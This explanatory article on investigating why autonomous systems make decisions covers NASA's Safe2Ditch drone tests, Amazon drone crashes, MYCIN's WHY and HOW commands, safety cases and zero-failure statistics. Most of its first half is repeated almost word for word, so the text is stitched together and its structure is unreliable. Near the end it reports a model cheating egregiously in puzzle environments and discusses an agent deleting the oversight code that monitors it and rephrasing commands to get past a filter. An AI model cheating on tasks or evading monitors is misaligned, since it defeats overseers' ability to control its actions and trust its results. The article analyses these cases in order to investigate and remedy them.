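# Interrogating the decisions of autonomous systems: how it is done, what it adds to safety, and why it is often neglected

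## What it means to ask a machine why it chose

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions and acts on them without direct human intervention. Delivery drones, driverless cars and software agents that operate a computer are all autonomous to some degree. Interrogating such a system's decision means finding out why it took one action instead of the others available. Engineers examine the system's records and internal states, and run it again under changed conditions. Some systems can also answer questions about themselves. This helps engineers investigate accidents and assess new designs. Some of the tools they use date back to a medical advice program of the 1970s.

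### A drone leaves its landing site

Safe2Ditch is a NASA prototype that takes over a small drone in an emergency and picks a place to bring it down. *Safe2Ditch Autonomous Crash Management System for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Glaab, Glaab and colleagues, 2018) lists its priorities as the safety of people on the ground, then of property, then of the drone. One component estimates how long the drone can stay in the air. Another rules out the sites on a stored list that are out of reach and scores the rest on distance, size and how reliably each stays clear. During the approach, the system uses a camera to look for moving objects. If it detects one at the chosen site, it lowers the site's score and diverts the drone if another site now ranks higher.

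Suppose a drone with a failing battery heads for a wide lawn in a park, turns away, and lands on a smaller patch of rough ground. A bystander sees only the turn. An investigator would ask whether the program had registered a person on the lawn, and whether anyone was there. She would also ask whether the drone would have turned had the lawn been empty, since the lawn might have dropped out of range as the battery drained. The answers lead to different repairs, because either a camera fault or a bad battery estimate could cause the same turn.

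NASA's own flight tests show why such questions matter. *Safe2Ditch Steer-to-Clear Development and Flight Testing* (Petty, Glaab and Glaab) describes nineteen flights in spring 2019 in which the drone had only one landing site. The team drove a radio-controlled car in circles in one quarter of the site, and the program was supposed to land the drone in the opposite quarter. It did so thirteen times. The team traced the other six outcomes to errors in the car's calculated position. The camera software had reliably found the car in the image, but errors in other sensor data sometimes made the conversion from image to ground coordinates inaccurate. Someone who knew only where the drone landed might have rewritten the landing rule, which was sound. The team could tell that the position was at fault because the program logged how many occupants it had counted in each quarter and which quarter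 it chose, and the car logged its own GPS position.

Timing matters too, because the estimate of the car's position that counts is the one the program has when it commits to a landing spot. On one of the successful flights, the program placed the car in the wrong quarter while the drone was above 47 metres, but in the right one from there down to 20 metres, the height at which it committed.

### Which systems decide anything

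Dennis and Fisher, in *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, distinguish autonomous systems from two simpler kinds. An automatic system follows a script with little or no room to deviate. An adaptive system continuously adjusts its behaviour to its surroundings, typically through feedback loops. Their example is a legged robot that walks in a straight line over tarmac, ice and sand. An adaptive controller takes smaller, slower steps on the ice and lifts the legs higher on the sand, but they would not call this decision-making. They would call the robot autonomous if it could also leave its line to examine an object of interest.

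An investigator can explain the robot's short steps by the ice, but nothing in the ground explains the detour, so the investigator has to know what the robot was trying to achieve. Dennis and Fisher note that an autonomous system may have many different reasons for a choice, and that an outside observer often cannot see them.

They also concede that the line is hard to draw, especially with a definition that does not depend on how the system works inside. Safe2Ditch is close to that line. The program chooses among alternatives when it switches sites, rather than just adapting as the autopilot does when it corrects for a gust, but it makes the choice with a short scoring formula. Autonomy also comes in degrees. PACT, a scale common in aerospace, runs from level 0, at which a human carries out the whole task, to level 5, at which the system acts alone and at most informs someone. At the levels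 in between, the system advises, or acts unless a human objects. So after a bad outcome, the first question may be whose decision it was.

### What, when and why

Engineers who check ordinary software want to know what it does and when. When software makes its own decisions, there is also the question of why it chooses to act as it does, according to *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013). Testers of a lift controller, for example, can confirm that the doors open when the car has stopped at a floor and never between floors. The programmer settled every case in advance, so the reasons for the controller's behaviour are the programmer's. The designers of a drone, by contrast, leave some choices to the program, in situations that nobody listed beforehand.

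The contrast is slightly overstated, since people debugging ordinary code also ask why. The stronger point is that someone has to check the system's reasons as well as its behaviour before it goes into service. Two drones might both keep clear of people throughout their trials, one because it detects and avoids them, and the other because it favours short grass, where nobody happened to stand. Their records of what they did and when would be identical, but they would behave differently if somebody lay down on a mown lawn.

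### Choosing danger knowingly or by mistake

Fisher, Dennis and Webster put the question why to work on one distinction above all. A system may pick a dangerous option although its own information marks the option as dangerous, or it may pick the option because its information is wrong. "Belief" in this setting means a stored value that the program treats as true when it chooses; the word implies nothing about a mind. For programs with explicit beliefs and intentions the requirement takes a logical form:

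B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ

Suppose an agent never intends to achieve anything it believes will later lead to something bad. It can still cause an accident if its beliefs about the world are false. Fisher, Dennis and Webster call such an agent "innocent". They therefore divide the question of whether a system is correct into two: whether it makes only correct choices given its beliefs, and how accurate and reliable those beliefs are.

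Safe2Ditch's six failures belong under the second heading, and so do two crashes of Amazon delivery drones in Oregon. On 16 December 2024 a drone descending to a landing pad cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet, fell and broke up. Four minutes later another did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports, from US National Transportation Safety Board documents, that faulty readings from lidar, a laser distance sensor, made the software register that the drones had landed. The software then shut down the motors, which is the right choice for a drone on the ground.

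Finding no fault with the program does not clear its designers, and the two headings overlap because some rules tolerate false beliefs better than others. If the software had required a second, independent sign of ground contact before cutting the motors, the same readings might have done no harm. According to Futurism, Bloomberg's sources made a similar point. They said that older versions carried backup sensors, since removed by Amazon, that would probably have prevented the shutdown. Amazon called the reporting misleading and rejected the inference.

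Knowing about a harm also differs from aiming at it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for the difference: an agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. The drone in the park might have predicted that the rough ground would wreck its airframe. If landing on the lawn were guaranteed to wreck it too, the lawn would be no more attractive, because the person would still be there, so the wreck was a foreseen side effect. If landing on the lawn were instead guaranteed to leave the person unharmed, the lawn would be at least as good as the rough ground, so the drone turned away to spare the person.

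This gives "why" a meaning that an experimenter can check by changing the situation and watching what the machine chooses, without first examining its internals. But Ward and colleagues show that this behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own model of the world only if the agent is robustly optimal, which means roughly that it keeps making the best available choice however the situation changes. Real systems fall short of that, and a less capable one may fail to change its choice for reasons unrelated to its aims.

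### Five terms, one turn

Arguments about machine decisions often slide between several meanings of "why". The turn over the park keeps them apart.

| Term | Meaning | In the drone's case |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Anything that helped to bring the action about | The weak battery, the working camera, the person on the lawn |
| Reason | The belief, goal, rule or internal state that in fact led the system to choose one action over another | The stored value "occupied", which pushed the lawn's score below that of the rough ground |
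| Explanation | An account of the reason for a human reader or listener, true or false | A message to the operator: "Diverted, site occupied" |
| Justification | Grounds for holding that the choice was right | A person really was on the lawn, and the rough ground was clear |
| Faithfulness | The property of an explanation that reports what actually produced the decision | The message is faithful if the value "occupied" did change the ranking |

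An explanation can be plausible and still unfaithful. Suppose the program rejected the lawn because it had dropped out of range, but the operator's display printed "site occupied" because the camera had also detected a person. The message is true of the lawn but misreports why the program rejected it. A counterfactual test would expose the error by changing only the person's presence and running the program again to see whether the drone still turns away. One such run can mislead when either condition alone would have caused the turn, so a careful investigator also runs the program with the lawn back in range, first with the person present and then without.

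Philosophers have drawn related distinctions between kinds of reasons for human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. The fact that he believes this explains the killing, but no reason justifies it. "Reason" in the table's sense is closest to this explanatory kind. Philosophers disagree about whether a false belief can ever justify an action. Some hold that a man who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin and tonic has a reason to drink it, given how things look to him; others hold that only the facts count. Verifying that an agent chooses well by its own beliefs addresses whether it had a reason in the first group's sense, but the person under the drone has more interest in whether the facts justified the choice.

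### The pilot and the program

Until recently, pilots decided where to go, when to change route and what to do in an emergency, while the autopilot held a path and steered round obstacles. Software is now taking over the pilot's decisions too, as *Verifiable Autonomy* (Fisher, 2015) describes. The safety argument for a conventional aircraft hardly examines these decisions. Fisher, Dennis and Webster observe that it usually assumes a pilot with the right information and abilities will act to keep the aircraft safe. When a program makes the choices, they argue, an assessor can examine them in detail.

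After an accident, investigators can ask a surviving pilot for reasons and compare the answer with the flight recorder. But they depend on the pilot's memory and candour, and they cannot put the pilot through the same minute again with one thing changed. Even honest experts have trouble reporting their own reasons. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey recounts that physicians very often could not say why the medical rules they believed and followed were correct. They answered so slowly and tentatively that he did not think they were reporting conscious steps.

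A program can save its state to a file when it makes a decision. Safe2Ditch stored the messages passed between its components, including the camera video, the computed position of each moving object and the drone's own position. An engineer can feed such a record back into the same software, check that it makes the same choice, and then change the object's recorded position to see whether the choice changes. The NASA team's simulations were similar. With perfect position data, the simulated drone landed in the predicted quarter every time, which fits the diagnosis of the six failures. This is a loose counterfactual test because, besides position errors, the simulation also left out wind, signal delay and camera misalignment.

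Replay requires the same software version and the same random numbers. Recorded video stops being valid once the altered drone flies a different path, because its camera would have seen something else. From that point, the engineer has to use a simulator and trust its output.

Interrogation is more limited when nobody can interpret the system's states. A neural network's internal values are as easy to store as any other numbers, but they aren't labelled to show which of them, if any, stands for "occupied". Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe the reasons for the actions of such systems as "often quite opaque". An investigator can still rerun the decision with changes, but she can't look up the reason for it. She can find out that removing the person from the image changes the turn. She needs further experiments, each starting from a guess, to find out whether the network responded to the person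 or to the person's shadow.

### Three kinds of system

How much an investigator can look up, and how much she has to find out by experiment, depends on what does the choosing.

A rational agent chooses using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. If the drone's agent has the goal of landing and believes that the chosen site is occupied and another is within reach, a plan might make it adopt the goal of reaching the other site. An engineer can read the plan, list the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice and see which plan they triggered. She can also use formal verification to check every choice the agent could make against a logical requirement. In Muehlhauser's interview, *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher said that such rules stay relatively transparent as their number grows, but that the proof methods scale badly, so designers should keep the agent small. The agent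 commonly sits on top of conventional control software that does the flying. Fisher had only anecdotal evidence of how common this arrangement is in commercial products.

A learned controller has no such list. It uses a policy, a mapping from what the system observes to what it does, that a neural network learned in training. The drone's policy might turn camera images and battery readings directly into steering commands. People can inspect all its inputs, outputs and internal numbers, but the designers wrote none of the rules that connect them.

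The third kind, the language-model agent, carries out a task by issuing commands or using software tools. Its transcript contains the instructions, the reasoning text that the model wrote (its chain of thought), the actions and their results. If it controlled the drone, it might write that the lawn looks occupied and then issue the command to divert. Anyone can read this reasoning, as they can a rational agent's list of beliefs. But a rational agent's stored belief triggers its plan, whereas the written reasoning may or may not report what produced the command. The neural network that generates the text is as opaque as the learned controller's.

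### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

MYCIN, an expert system of the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and their treatment by applying several hundred if-then rules. Its explanation commands began as an aid for its programmers. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the project's own history, describes a command named RULE that was in place by 1973 and displayed the rule behind MYCIN's current question. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added HOW, and by 1975 the two commands let a doctor move up and down the whole chain of reasoning.

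## What it means to ask a machine why it chose

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes decisions and acts on them without direct human intervention. Delivery drones, driverless cars and software agents that operate a computer are all autonomous to some degree. Interrogating a system's decision means establishing why it took one action when others were available. Engineers do this by examining the system's records and internal states, and by running it again under changed conditions. Some systems can also answer questions about themselves. Interrogation helps people investigate accidents and assess new designs, and some of its tools date back to a medical advice program of the 1970s.

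### A drone leaves its landing site

Safe2Ditch is a NASA prototype that takes over a small drone in an emergency and picks a place to bring it down. *Safe2Ditch Autonomous Crash Management System for Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Glaab, Glaab and colleagues, 2018) lists the system's priorities, in order, as the safety of people on the ground, property, and the drone itself. One component estimates how long the drone can stay in the air. Another rules out stored landing sites that are out of reach and scores the rest on distance, size and how reliably each stays clear. During the approach, the system uses a camera to detect moving objects. If it detects one at the chosen site, it lowers that site's score, and the drone diverts if another site now ranks higher.

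Suppose a drone with a failing battery heads for a wide lawn in a park, turns away, and lands on a smaller patch of rough ground. A bystander sees only the turn. An investigator would ask whether the program had registered a person on the lawn, and whether anyone was in fact there. She would also ask whether the drone would have turned if the lawn had been empty, since the lawn might have dropped out of range as the battery drained. The answers affect what needs fixing, because a camera fault and a bad battery estimate could cause the same turn but require different repairs.

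NASA's flight tests show why such questions matter. *Safe2Ditch Steer-to-Clear Development and Flight Testing* (Petty, Glaab and Glaab) describes nineteen flights in spring 2019 in which the drone had only one landing site. The team drove a radio-controlled car in circles in one quarter of the site, and the program was supposed to land the drone in the opposite quarter. It did so thirteen times. The team traced the other six outcomes to a wrong position for the car. The camera software had reliably found the car in the image, but errors in other sensor data sometimes made the conversion from image to ground coordinates inaccurate. Someone who knew only where the drone had landed might have rewritten the landing rule, which was sound. The team could identify the actual fault because the program logged how many occupants it had counted in each quarter and which quarter it chose, while the car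 logged its own GPS position.

Timing also matters, because the program committed to a landing spot at 20 metres, and what counts is where it placed the car at that height. On one of the successful flights, it placed the car in the wrong quarter while the drone was above 47 metres, but in the right one from there down to 20 metres.

### Which systems decide anything

In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher distinguish autonomous systems from two simpler kinds. An automatic system follows a script with little or no room to deviate. An adaptive system continuously adjusts its behaviour to its surroundings, typically through feedback loops. Their example is a legged robot that walks in a straight line over tarmac, ice and sand. An adaptive controller makes the robot take smaller, slower steps on ice and lift its legs higher on sand, but Dennis and Fisher would not call this decision-making.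 They would call the robot autonomous if it could also leave its line to examine an object of interest.

The ice explains the robot's short steps, but nothing in the ground explains its detour. To make sense of the detour, an investigator has to know what goal the robot was pursuing. Dennis and Fisher note that an autonomous system may have many different reasons for a choice, and that an outside observer often cannot see them.

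They also concede that the line is hard to draw, especially if the definition can't depend on how the system works internally. Safe2Ditch is a borderline case. It chooses among alternatives when it switches sites, whereas the autopilot adapts when it corrects for a gust, but a short scoring formula determines the choice. Autonomy also comes in degrees. PACT, a scale common in aerospace, runs from level 0, at which a human carries out the whole task, to level 5, at which the system acts alone and at most informs someone. At the levels in between, the system advises or acts unless a human objects. An investigation of a bad outcome may therefore first need to establish whose decision it was.

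### What, when and why

Engineers who check ordinary software want to know what it does and when. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) says that software that makes its own decisions also raises the question of why it chooses to do what it does. Testers of a lift controller can confirm that the doors open when the car has stopped at a floor and never between floors. The programmer settled every case in advance, so asking why the doors open leads back to the programmer. A drone's designers, however, leave some choices to the program, in situations that nobody listed beforehand.

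People debugging ordinary code also ask why it did something, but with an autonomous system, the answer becomes part of what someone has to check before the system goes into service. Two drones could both keep clear of people throughout their trials for different reasons. One detects people and avoids them, while the other favours short grass, where nobody happened to stand during the trials. Their records of what they did and when would be identical, but they would behave differently if somebody lay down on a mown lawn.

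### Choosing danger knowingly or by mistake

Fisher, Dennis and Webster put the question why to work on one distinction above all. A system may pick a dangerous option although its own information marks the option as dangerous, or it may pick the option because its information is wrong. "Belief" in this setting means a stored value that the program treats as true when it chooses; the word implies nothing about a mind. For programs with explicit beliefs and intentions the requirement takes a logical form:

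B(φ ⇒ ◊bad) ⇒ ¬Iφ

If the agent believes (B) that achieving φ will eventually (◊) lead to something bad, it does not intend (I) to achieve φ. An agent that meets this condition can still cause an accident when its beliefs about the world are false. Fisher, Dennis and Webster call such an agent "innocent". They therefore divide the old question of whether a system is correct into two: whether it makes only correct choices given its beliefs, and how accurate and reliable those beliefs are.

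Safe2Ditch's six failures belong under the second heading, and so does a more damaging case. On 16 December 2024, an Amazon delivery drone descending to a landing pad in Oregon cut power to its six propellers at 217 feet and crashed. Four minutes later, another did the same at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports, citing US National Transportation Safety Board documents, that faulty readings from lidar, a laser distance sensor, made the software register that the drones had landed. Shutting down the motors would have been the right choice if they had.

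The designers may be at fault even if the program is not. The two headings overlap, because a rule can be more or less tolerant of a false belief. If the software had required a second, independent sign of ground contact before cutting the motors, the same readings might have done no harm. According to Futurism, Bloomberg's sources made a similar point. They said that older versions had backup sensors, since removed by Amazon, that would probably have prevented the shutdown. Amazon called the reporting misleading and rejected the inference.

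Knowing that an action will cause harm also differs from aiming at the harm. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for the difference. An agent intended an outcome of its action if another action would have been at least as good for the agent, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Suppose the program of the drone in the park predicted that the rough ground would wreck the airframe. If landing on the lawn were guaranteed to wreck it too, the lawn would be no more attractive, because the person would still be there, so the wreck was a foreseen side effect. If landing on the lawn were instead guaranteed to leave the person unharmed, the lawn would be at least as good as the rough ground, so the drone turned away in order to spare the person.

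This gives "why" a meaning that an experimenter can check by changing the situation and watching the choice, without first examining the machine's internals. However, Ward and colleagues show that this behavioural test agrees with a definition based on the agent's own model of the world only if the agent is robustly optimal, which means roughly that it keeps making the best available choice however the situation changes. Real systems fall short of that, and a less capable one may fail to change its choice for reasons unrelated to its aims.

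### Five terms, one turn

Arguments about machine decisions often slide between several meanings of "why". The turn over the park keeps them apart.

| Term | Meaning | In the drone's case |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Anything that helped to bring the action about | The weak battery, the working camera, the person on the lawn |
| Reason | The belief, goal, rule or internal state that in fact led the system to choose one action over another | The stored value "occupied", which pushed the lawn's score below that of the rough ground |
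| Explanation | An account of the reason for a human reader or listener, true or false | A message to the operator: "Diverted, site occupied" |
| Justification | Grounds for holding that the choice was right | A person really was on the lawn, and the rough ground was clear |
| Faithfulness | The property of an explanation that reports what actually produced the decision | The message is faithful if the value "occupied" did change the ranking |

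An explanation can be plausible and still unfaithful. Suppose the program struck the lawn off the list because it had dropped out of range, but the operator's display printed "site occupied" because the camera had also picked someone up. The message would be right that the lawn was occupied but wrong about why the program rejected it. A counterfactual test, which changes one condition and runs the program again, would cast doubt on the message, because the drone would still turn away with the person gone. But a single rerun can mislead when two conditions were each enough to cause the turn. A record of which check removed the lawn from the list then shows which condition the program acted on.

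Philosophers draw a related distinction between reasons that justify a human action and reasons that explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the example of Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. No reason justifies the killing, but the fact that he believes this explains it. The table's sense of "reason" is closest to this explanatory kind. Philosophers disagree about whether a false belief can ever justify an action. Some hold that a man who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin and tonic has a reason to drink it, given how things look to him; others hold that only the facts count. An agent that chooses well by its own beliefs meets the first standard, but the safety of the people beneath the drone also depends on whether those beliefs are true.

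### The pilot and the program

On a conventional aircraft, according to *Verifiable Autonomy* (Fisher, 2015), an autopilot can hold a path and steer round obstacles, while the pilot decides where to go, when to change route and what to do in an emergency. On an autonomous aircraft, software makes the pilot's decisions too. People who argue that a conventional aircraft is safe hardly examine those decisions. Fisher, Dennis and Webster observe that they usually assume a pilot with the right information and abilities will act to keep the aircraft safe. When a program makes the decisions, an assessor can examine them in detail.

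After an accident, investigators can ask a surviving pilot why they acted as they did and compare the answer with the flight recorder data. But they depend on the pilot's memory and honesty, and they cannot rerun the same minute with the same pilot and one thing changed. Even honest experts have trouble reporting their own reasons. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey recounts that physicians very often could not say why the medical rules they believed and followed were correct. They answered so slowly and tentatively that he did not think they were reporting conscious steps.

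A program can save its state to a file when it makes a choice. Safe2Ditch stored the messages that passed between its components, including the camera video, the computed position of each moving object and the drone's own position. With a sufficiently complete record, an engineer can feed the data back into the same software, check that it makes the same choice, and then change the object's position to see whether the choice changes. The NASA team's simulations were similar. With perfect position data, the simulated drone landed in the predicted quarter every time, which fits the diagnosis of the six failures. This is a loose counterfactual test, because the simulations also left out wind and camera misalignment.

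Replay requires the same software version and the same random numbers. Once the altered drone flies a different path, the recorded video is no longer valid, because the camera would have seen something else. From that point the engineer has to use a simulator and trust that it is accurate.

Finding the reason for a decision is harder when nobody can read the system's internal states. A neural network's internal values are as easy to store as any other numbers, but they have no labels to show which of them, if any, stands for "occupied". Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe the reasons for the actions of such systems as "often quite opaque". An investigator can still rerun the decision and alter its conditions, but she can't look up the reason. She can find out that removing the person from the image changes the turn. To learn whether the network responded to the person or to the person's shadow,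 she needs further experiments, each of which has to start from a guess.

### Three kinds of system

How much an investigator can look up, and how much she has to find out by experiment, depends on what does the choosing.

A rational agent chooses using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The drone's agent might have a plan that applies when it has the goal of landing, believes that someone is on the chosen site and believes that another site is in reach. The plan makes the agent adopt the goal of reaching the other site. An engineer can read the plan, list the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice and see which plan they triggered. She can also use formal verification, which checks the choices the agent could make against a logical requirement. Fisher told Muehlhauser, in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, that such rules stay relatively transparent as their number grows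 but that the proof methods scale badly, so the aim is to keep the agent small. It sits on top of conventional control software that flies the drone. Fisher had only anecdotal evidence of how common this arrangement is in commercial products.

A learned controller has no such list. Instead, a neural network learns a policy, a mapping from what the system observes to what it does, during training. In the drone, the policy might turn camera images and battery readings directly into steering commands. The developers can inspect all the policy's inputs, outputs and internal numbers, but they did not write the rules that connect them.

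A language-model agent carries out a task by issuing commands or using software tools. Its transcript holds the instructions, the reasoning text that the model wrote (its chain of thought), the actions and their results. An agent in charge of the drone might write that the lawn looks occupied and then issue the command to divert. The transcript resembles a rational agent's list of beliefs in that anyone can read it. But a rational agent's stored belief triggers its plan, while the model's written reasoning may or may not report what produced the command. The model itself is a neural network as opaque as the learned controller's.

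### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

The practice of asking a program such questions owes much to MYCIN, a 1970s expert system that applied if-then rules to advise doctors on infections. Its commands for questioning it began as an aid for programmers. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, describes a command called RULE, in place by 1973, that displayed the rule behind MYCIN's current question. Randall Davis then turned RULE into WHY and added HOW, and by 1975 a user could move up and down the whole chain of reasoning.

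*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established three properties of the organism, and if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again moves up a level, to the goal of identifying the organism. Typing HOW moves down, to show how MYCIN established the three properties. For one it names the rule that produced it, and for another it cites the doctor's answer to question 11.

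These answers came from a "history tree", a record of every goal MYCIN had pursued, the rules it had tried for each, and whether each rule had succeeded or failed. Because the program built its explanations from this record, they were accurate about how it had used its rules. The tree also let it answer negative questions, such as why it had not reached a certain conclusion.

The project's members wanted explanations for understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. The last two purposes call for some caution, since an explanation can persuade a doctor without being true. MYCIN could cite its rules but not justify them. One rule barred prescribing tetracycline to patients under eight, but nobody had stored the medical reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens permanent teeth. In other cases there was no medical reason to store, and Clancey found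 that MYCIN often pursued one hypothesis before another only because it tried its rules in numerical order, which was the order in which people had typed them in.

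## What the reasons add to a safety argument

A doctor who typed WHY was deciding whether to trust one piece of advice, but someone who approves an autonomous system for service has to judge everything it might do. In safety-critical industries, this judgment is usually based on a safety case, which *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes as a justification of the system's safety "for a given application in a defined operating environment". For example, a safety case for flying a drone over farmland does not cover flying the same drone over a city park.

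### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "the drone can land safely in public parks". This is too broad to test, so the developers split it into narrower claims until evidence can support or refute each one directly. They might claim that the drone detects people at a landing site and that it diverts when it detects someone. Their evidence might include 500 trial landings in which the drone kept clear of everyone. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, and it needs its own support. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems with machine-learning components, call such support a side claim. One side claim would be that the trial sites resembled the parks where the drone will fly.

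*Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the SCSC, a British professional network for safety-critical systems, asks people writing an assurance case to justify any difference between the setting that produced the evidence and the setting the claim covers. It also warns them against looking only for supporting evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues make the search for counter-evidence part of the case by listing "defeaters". A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt it.

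Evidence about reasons can enter at any of these points. A log in which the stored value "occupied" lowers a site's score supports the claim that the drone diverts because it detects people. A log in which the drone lands on a site it had marked as occupied rebuts that claim. If engineers discover that the drone favours short grass, where nobody happened to stand, they have an undercutting defeater, because the record of 500 landings is still accurate but no longer supports the claim about detection.

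### What a clean test record can prove

Even without such a defeater, 500 clean landings prove less than one might expect. Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

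Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. For 500 landings the bound is 0.6%, or one failure in about 167 landings. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the formula to surgeons for n above 30. They wanted surgeons to remember it when reading about an operation with no reported complications, or when they had not yet seen a disaster themselves.

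When failures are rare, as with driverless cars, the formula requires a great deal of testing. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as the standard and treated each mile as a trial. Dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

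That is the most favourable case. By the same method, a single death during the trial would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to cover 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate the death rate to within 20% instead of just bounding it. Less severe outcomes are much easier to measure. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million injury-free miles would be enough to meet that standard.

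A larger fleet of ten thousand cars, driving at the same speed, would cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but the public would be sharing the roads with those cars before anyone had demonstrated that they were safe. The calculation also assumes a constant failure rate, which a software update or a move to a snowier city could change.

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only a car's miles and failures, and leaves out everything else known about it. A researcher who revisited the problem with colleagues objects to this in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list. He writes that nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence beforehand, and that how much confidence safe driving then gives depends heavily on that starting point. He adds that strong claims remain hard to prove. *The Role of Informative Priors in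 Zero Numerator Problems* makes the statistical case for including prior information when no failure has yet occurred. Priors meant to express ignorance can then lead to conflicting conclusions, because there is too little data to override them.

In a simple model, knowledge of a system's reasons might count as part of an assessor's earlier evidence. If that evidence is worth b failure-free trials, then after n actual failure-free trials her 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/(n + b). (Formally, her prior for the failure rate is a Beta(1, b) distribution.) For the car, b would have to be tens of millions of miles to make much difference. An engineer can show that the car brakes because it detects pedestrians, but no accepted method converts that finding into miles. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence from several sources of doubt as a research topic, and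 expect assessors to rely on qualitative judgement in many cases. Evidence about reasons can therefore strengthen a safety case, but it does not give a value for b.

### Right answers on wrong grounds

The best-known example of what reasons can reveal comes from an American research project in the mid-1990s. It trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. The neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as higher-risk than a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

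Another model, trained on the same data, consisted of rules that people could read. One rule implied that asthma lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment brought their death rate below the average. If a hospital had followed the rule and sent these patients home, they would have lost the treatment that lowered their risk.

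Testing on more patients from the same records would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same intensive care. In such a test, the rule would have made the model look more accurate. The researchers suspected that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, but they feared there were similar patterns that nobody had spotted, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients.

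The discovery required both reading the rule and having the medical knowledge to see that it was dangerous. Someone without that knowledge might have taken the rule for a finding about asthma.

### Behaviour in new conditions

The asthma pattern would have held for as long as hospitals kept treating these patients the same way. Someone who knows what a prediction depends on can work out which changes would make it unreliable. A test score alone is not enough to do this, because two systems with the same score may depend on different things.

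McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, compared two neural networks that predicted whether an intensive-care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The networks were almost equally accurate, at 86.5% and 87.1%. The team then used DeepLIFT, which scores how much each input contributes to a network's output. The first network gave almost no weight to age or gender, and more weight to things a clinician would consider, such as the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode. The second relied more on age and gender.

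If age relates to readiness differently at another hospital, the second network's performance would probably drop more than the first's. This prediction still needs testing, since McDermid and colleagues did not report trying the networks at other hospitals. They also warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, because a model that ignores gender can still treat men and women unequally through other inputs.

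Investigators can look directly for the conditions under which a language-model agent misbehaves. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate alarming behaviour by AI models, reports that Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated egregiously in puzzle environments. Instructions rarely stopped it, but most of the cheating disappeared when the model played against a human. An assessor who knew only the cheating rate on puzzles might expect the same rate everywhere. The experiment suggests that some feature of solitary puzzles encourages the cheating, although changing the opponent once does not show which one.

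### Choosing the remedy

The same essay opens with an agent that deletes the oversight code monitoring its actions. The agent may have been confused. For example, it might have deleted the monitor because it seemed to slow the program down. In that case the developers can add a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them. If the agent knew the code was there to watch it and wanted to escape supervision, it would rephrase the command or find another route to get past the filter. The developers would then need stronger and more expensive controls, which might also make the agent less useful.

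The essay calls the action a mistake if the agent caused harm without realising it, and misalignment if the agent knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead. This resembles the earlier distinction between false beliefs and bad choices, but here it determines whether a safeguard will work. Investigators cannot tell which one occurred from how alarming the action looks, since many alarming actions by agents have turned out to have benign explanations.

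Installing the stronger controls makes sense as an emergency measure, when the code has just disappeared and nobody knows why. If developers always did this, they would spend money on controls meant for hostile agents even when an agent was only confused. According to the essay, they are likely to resist expensive measures unless someone can show that they are needed.

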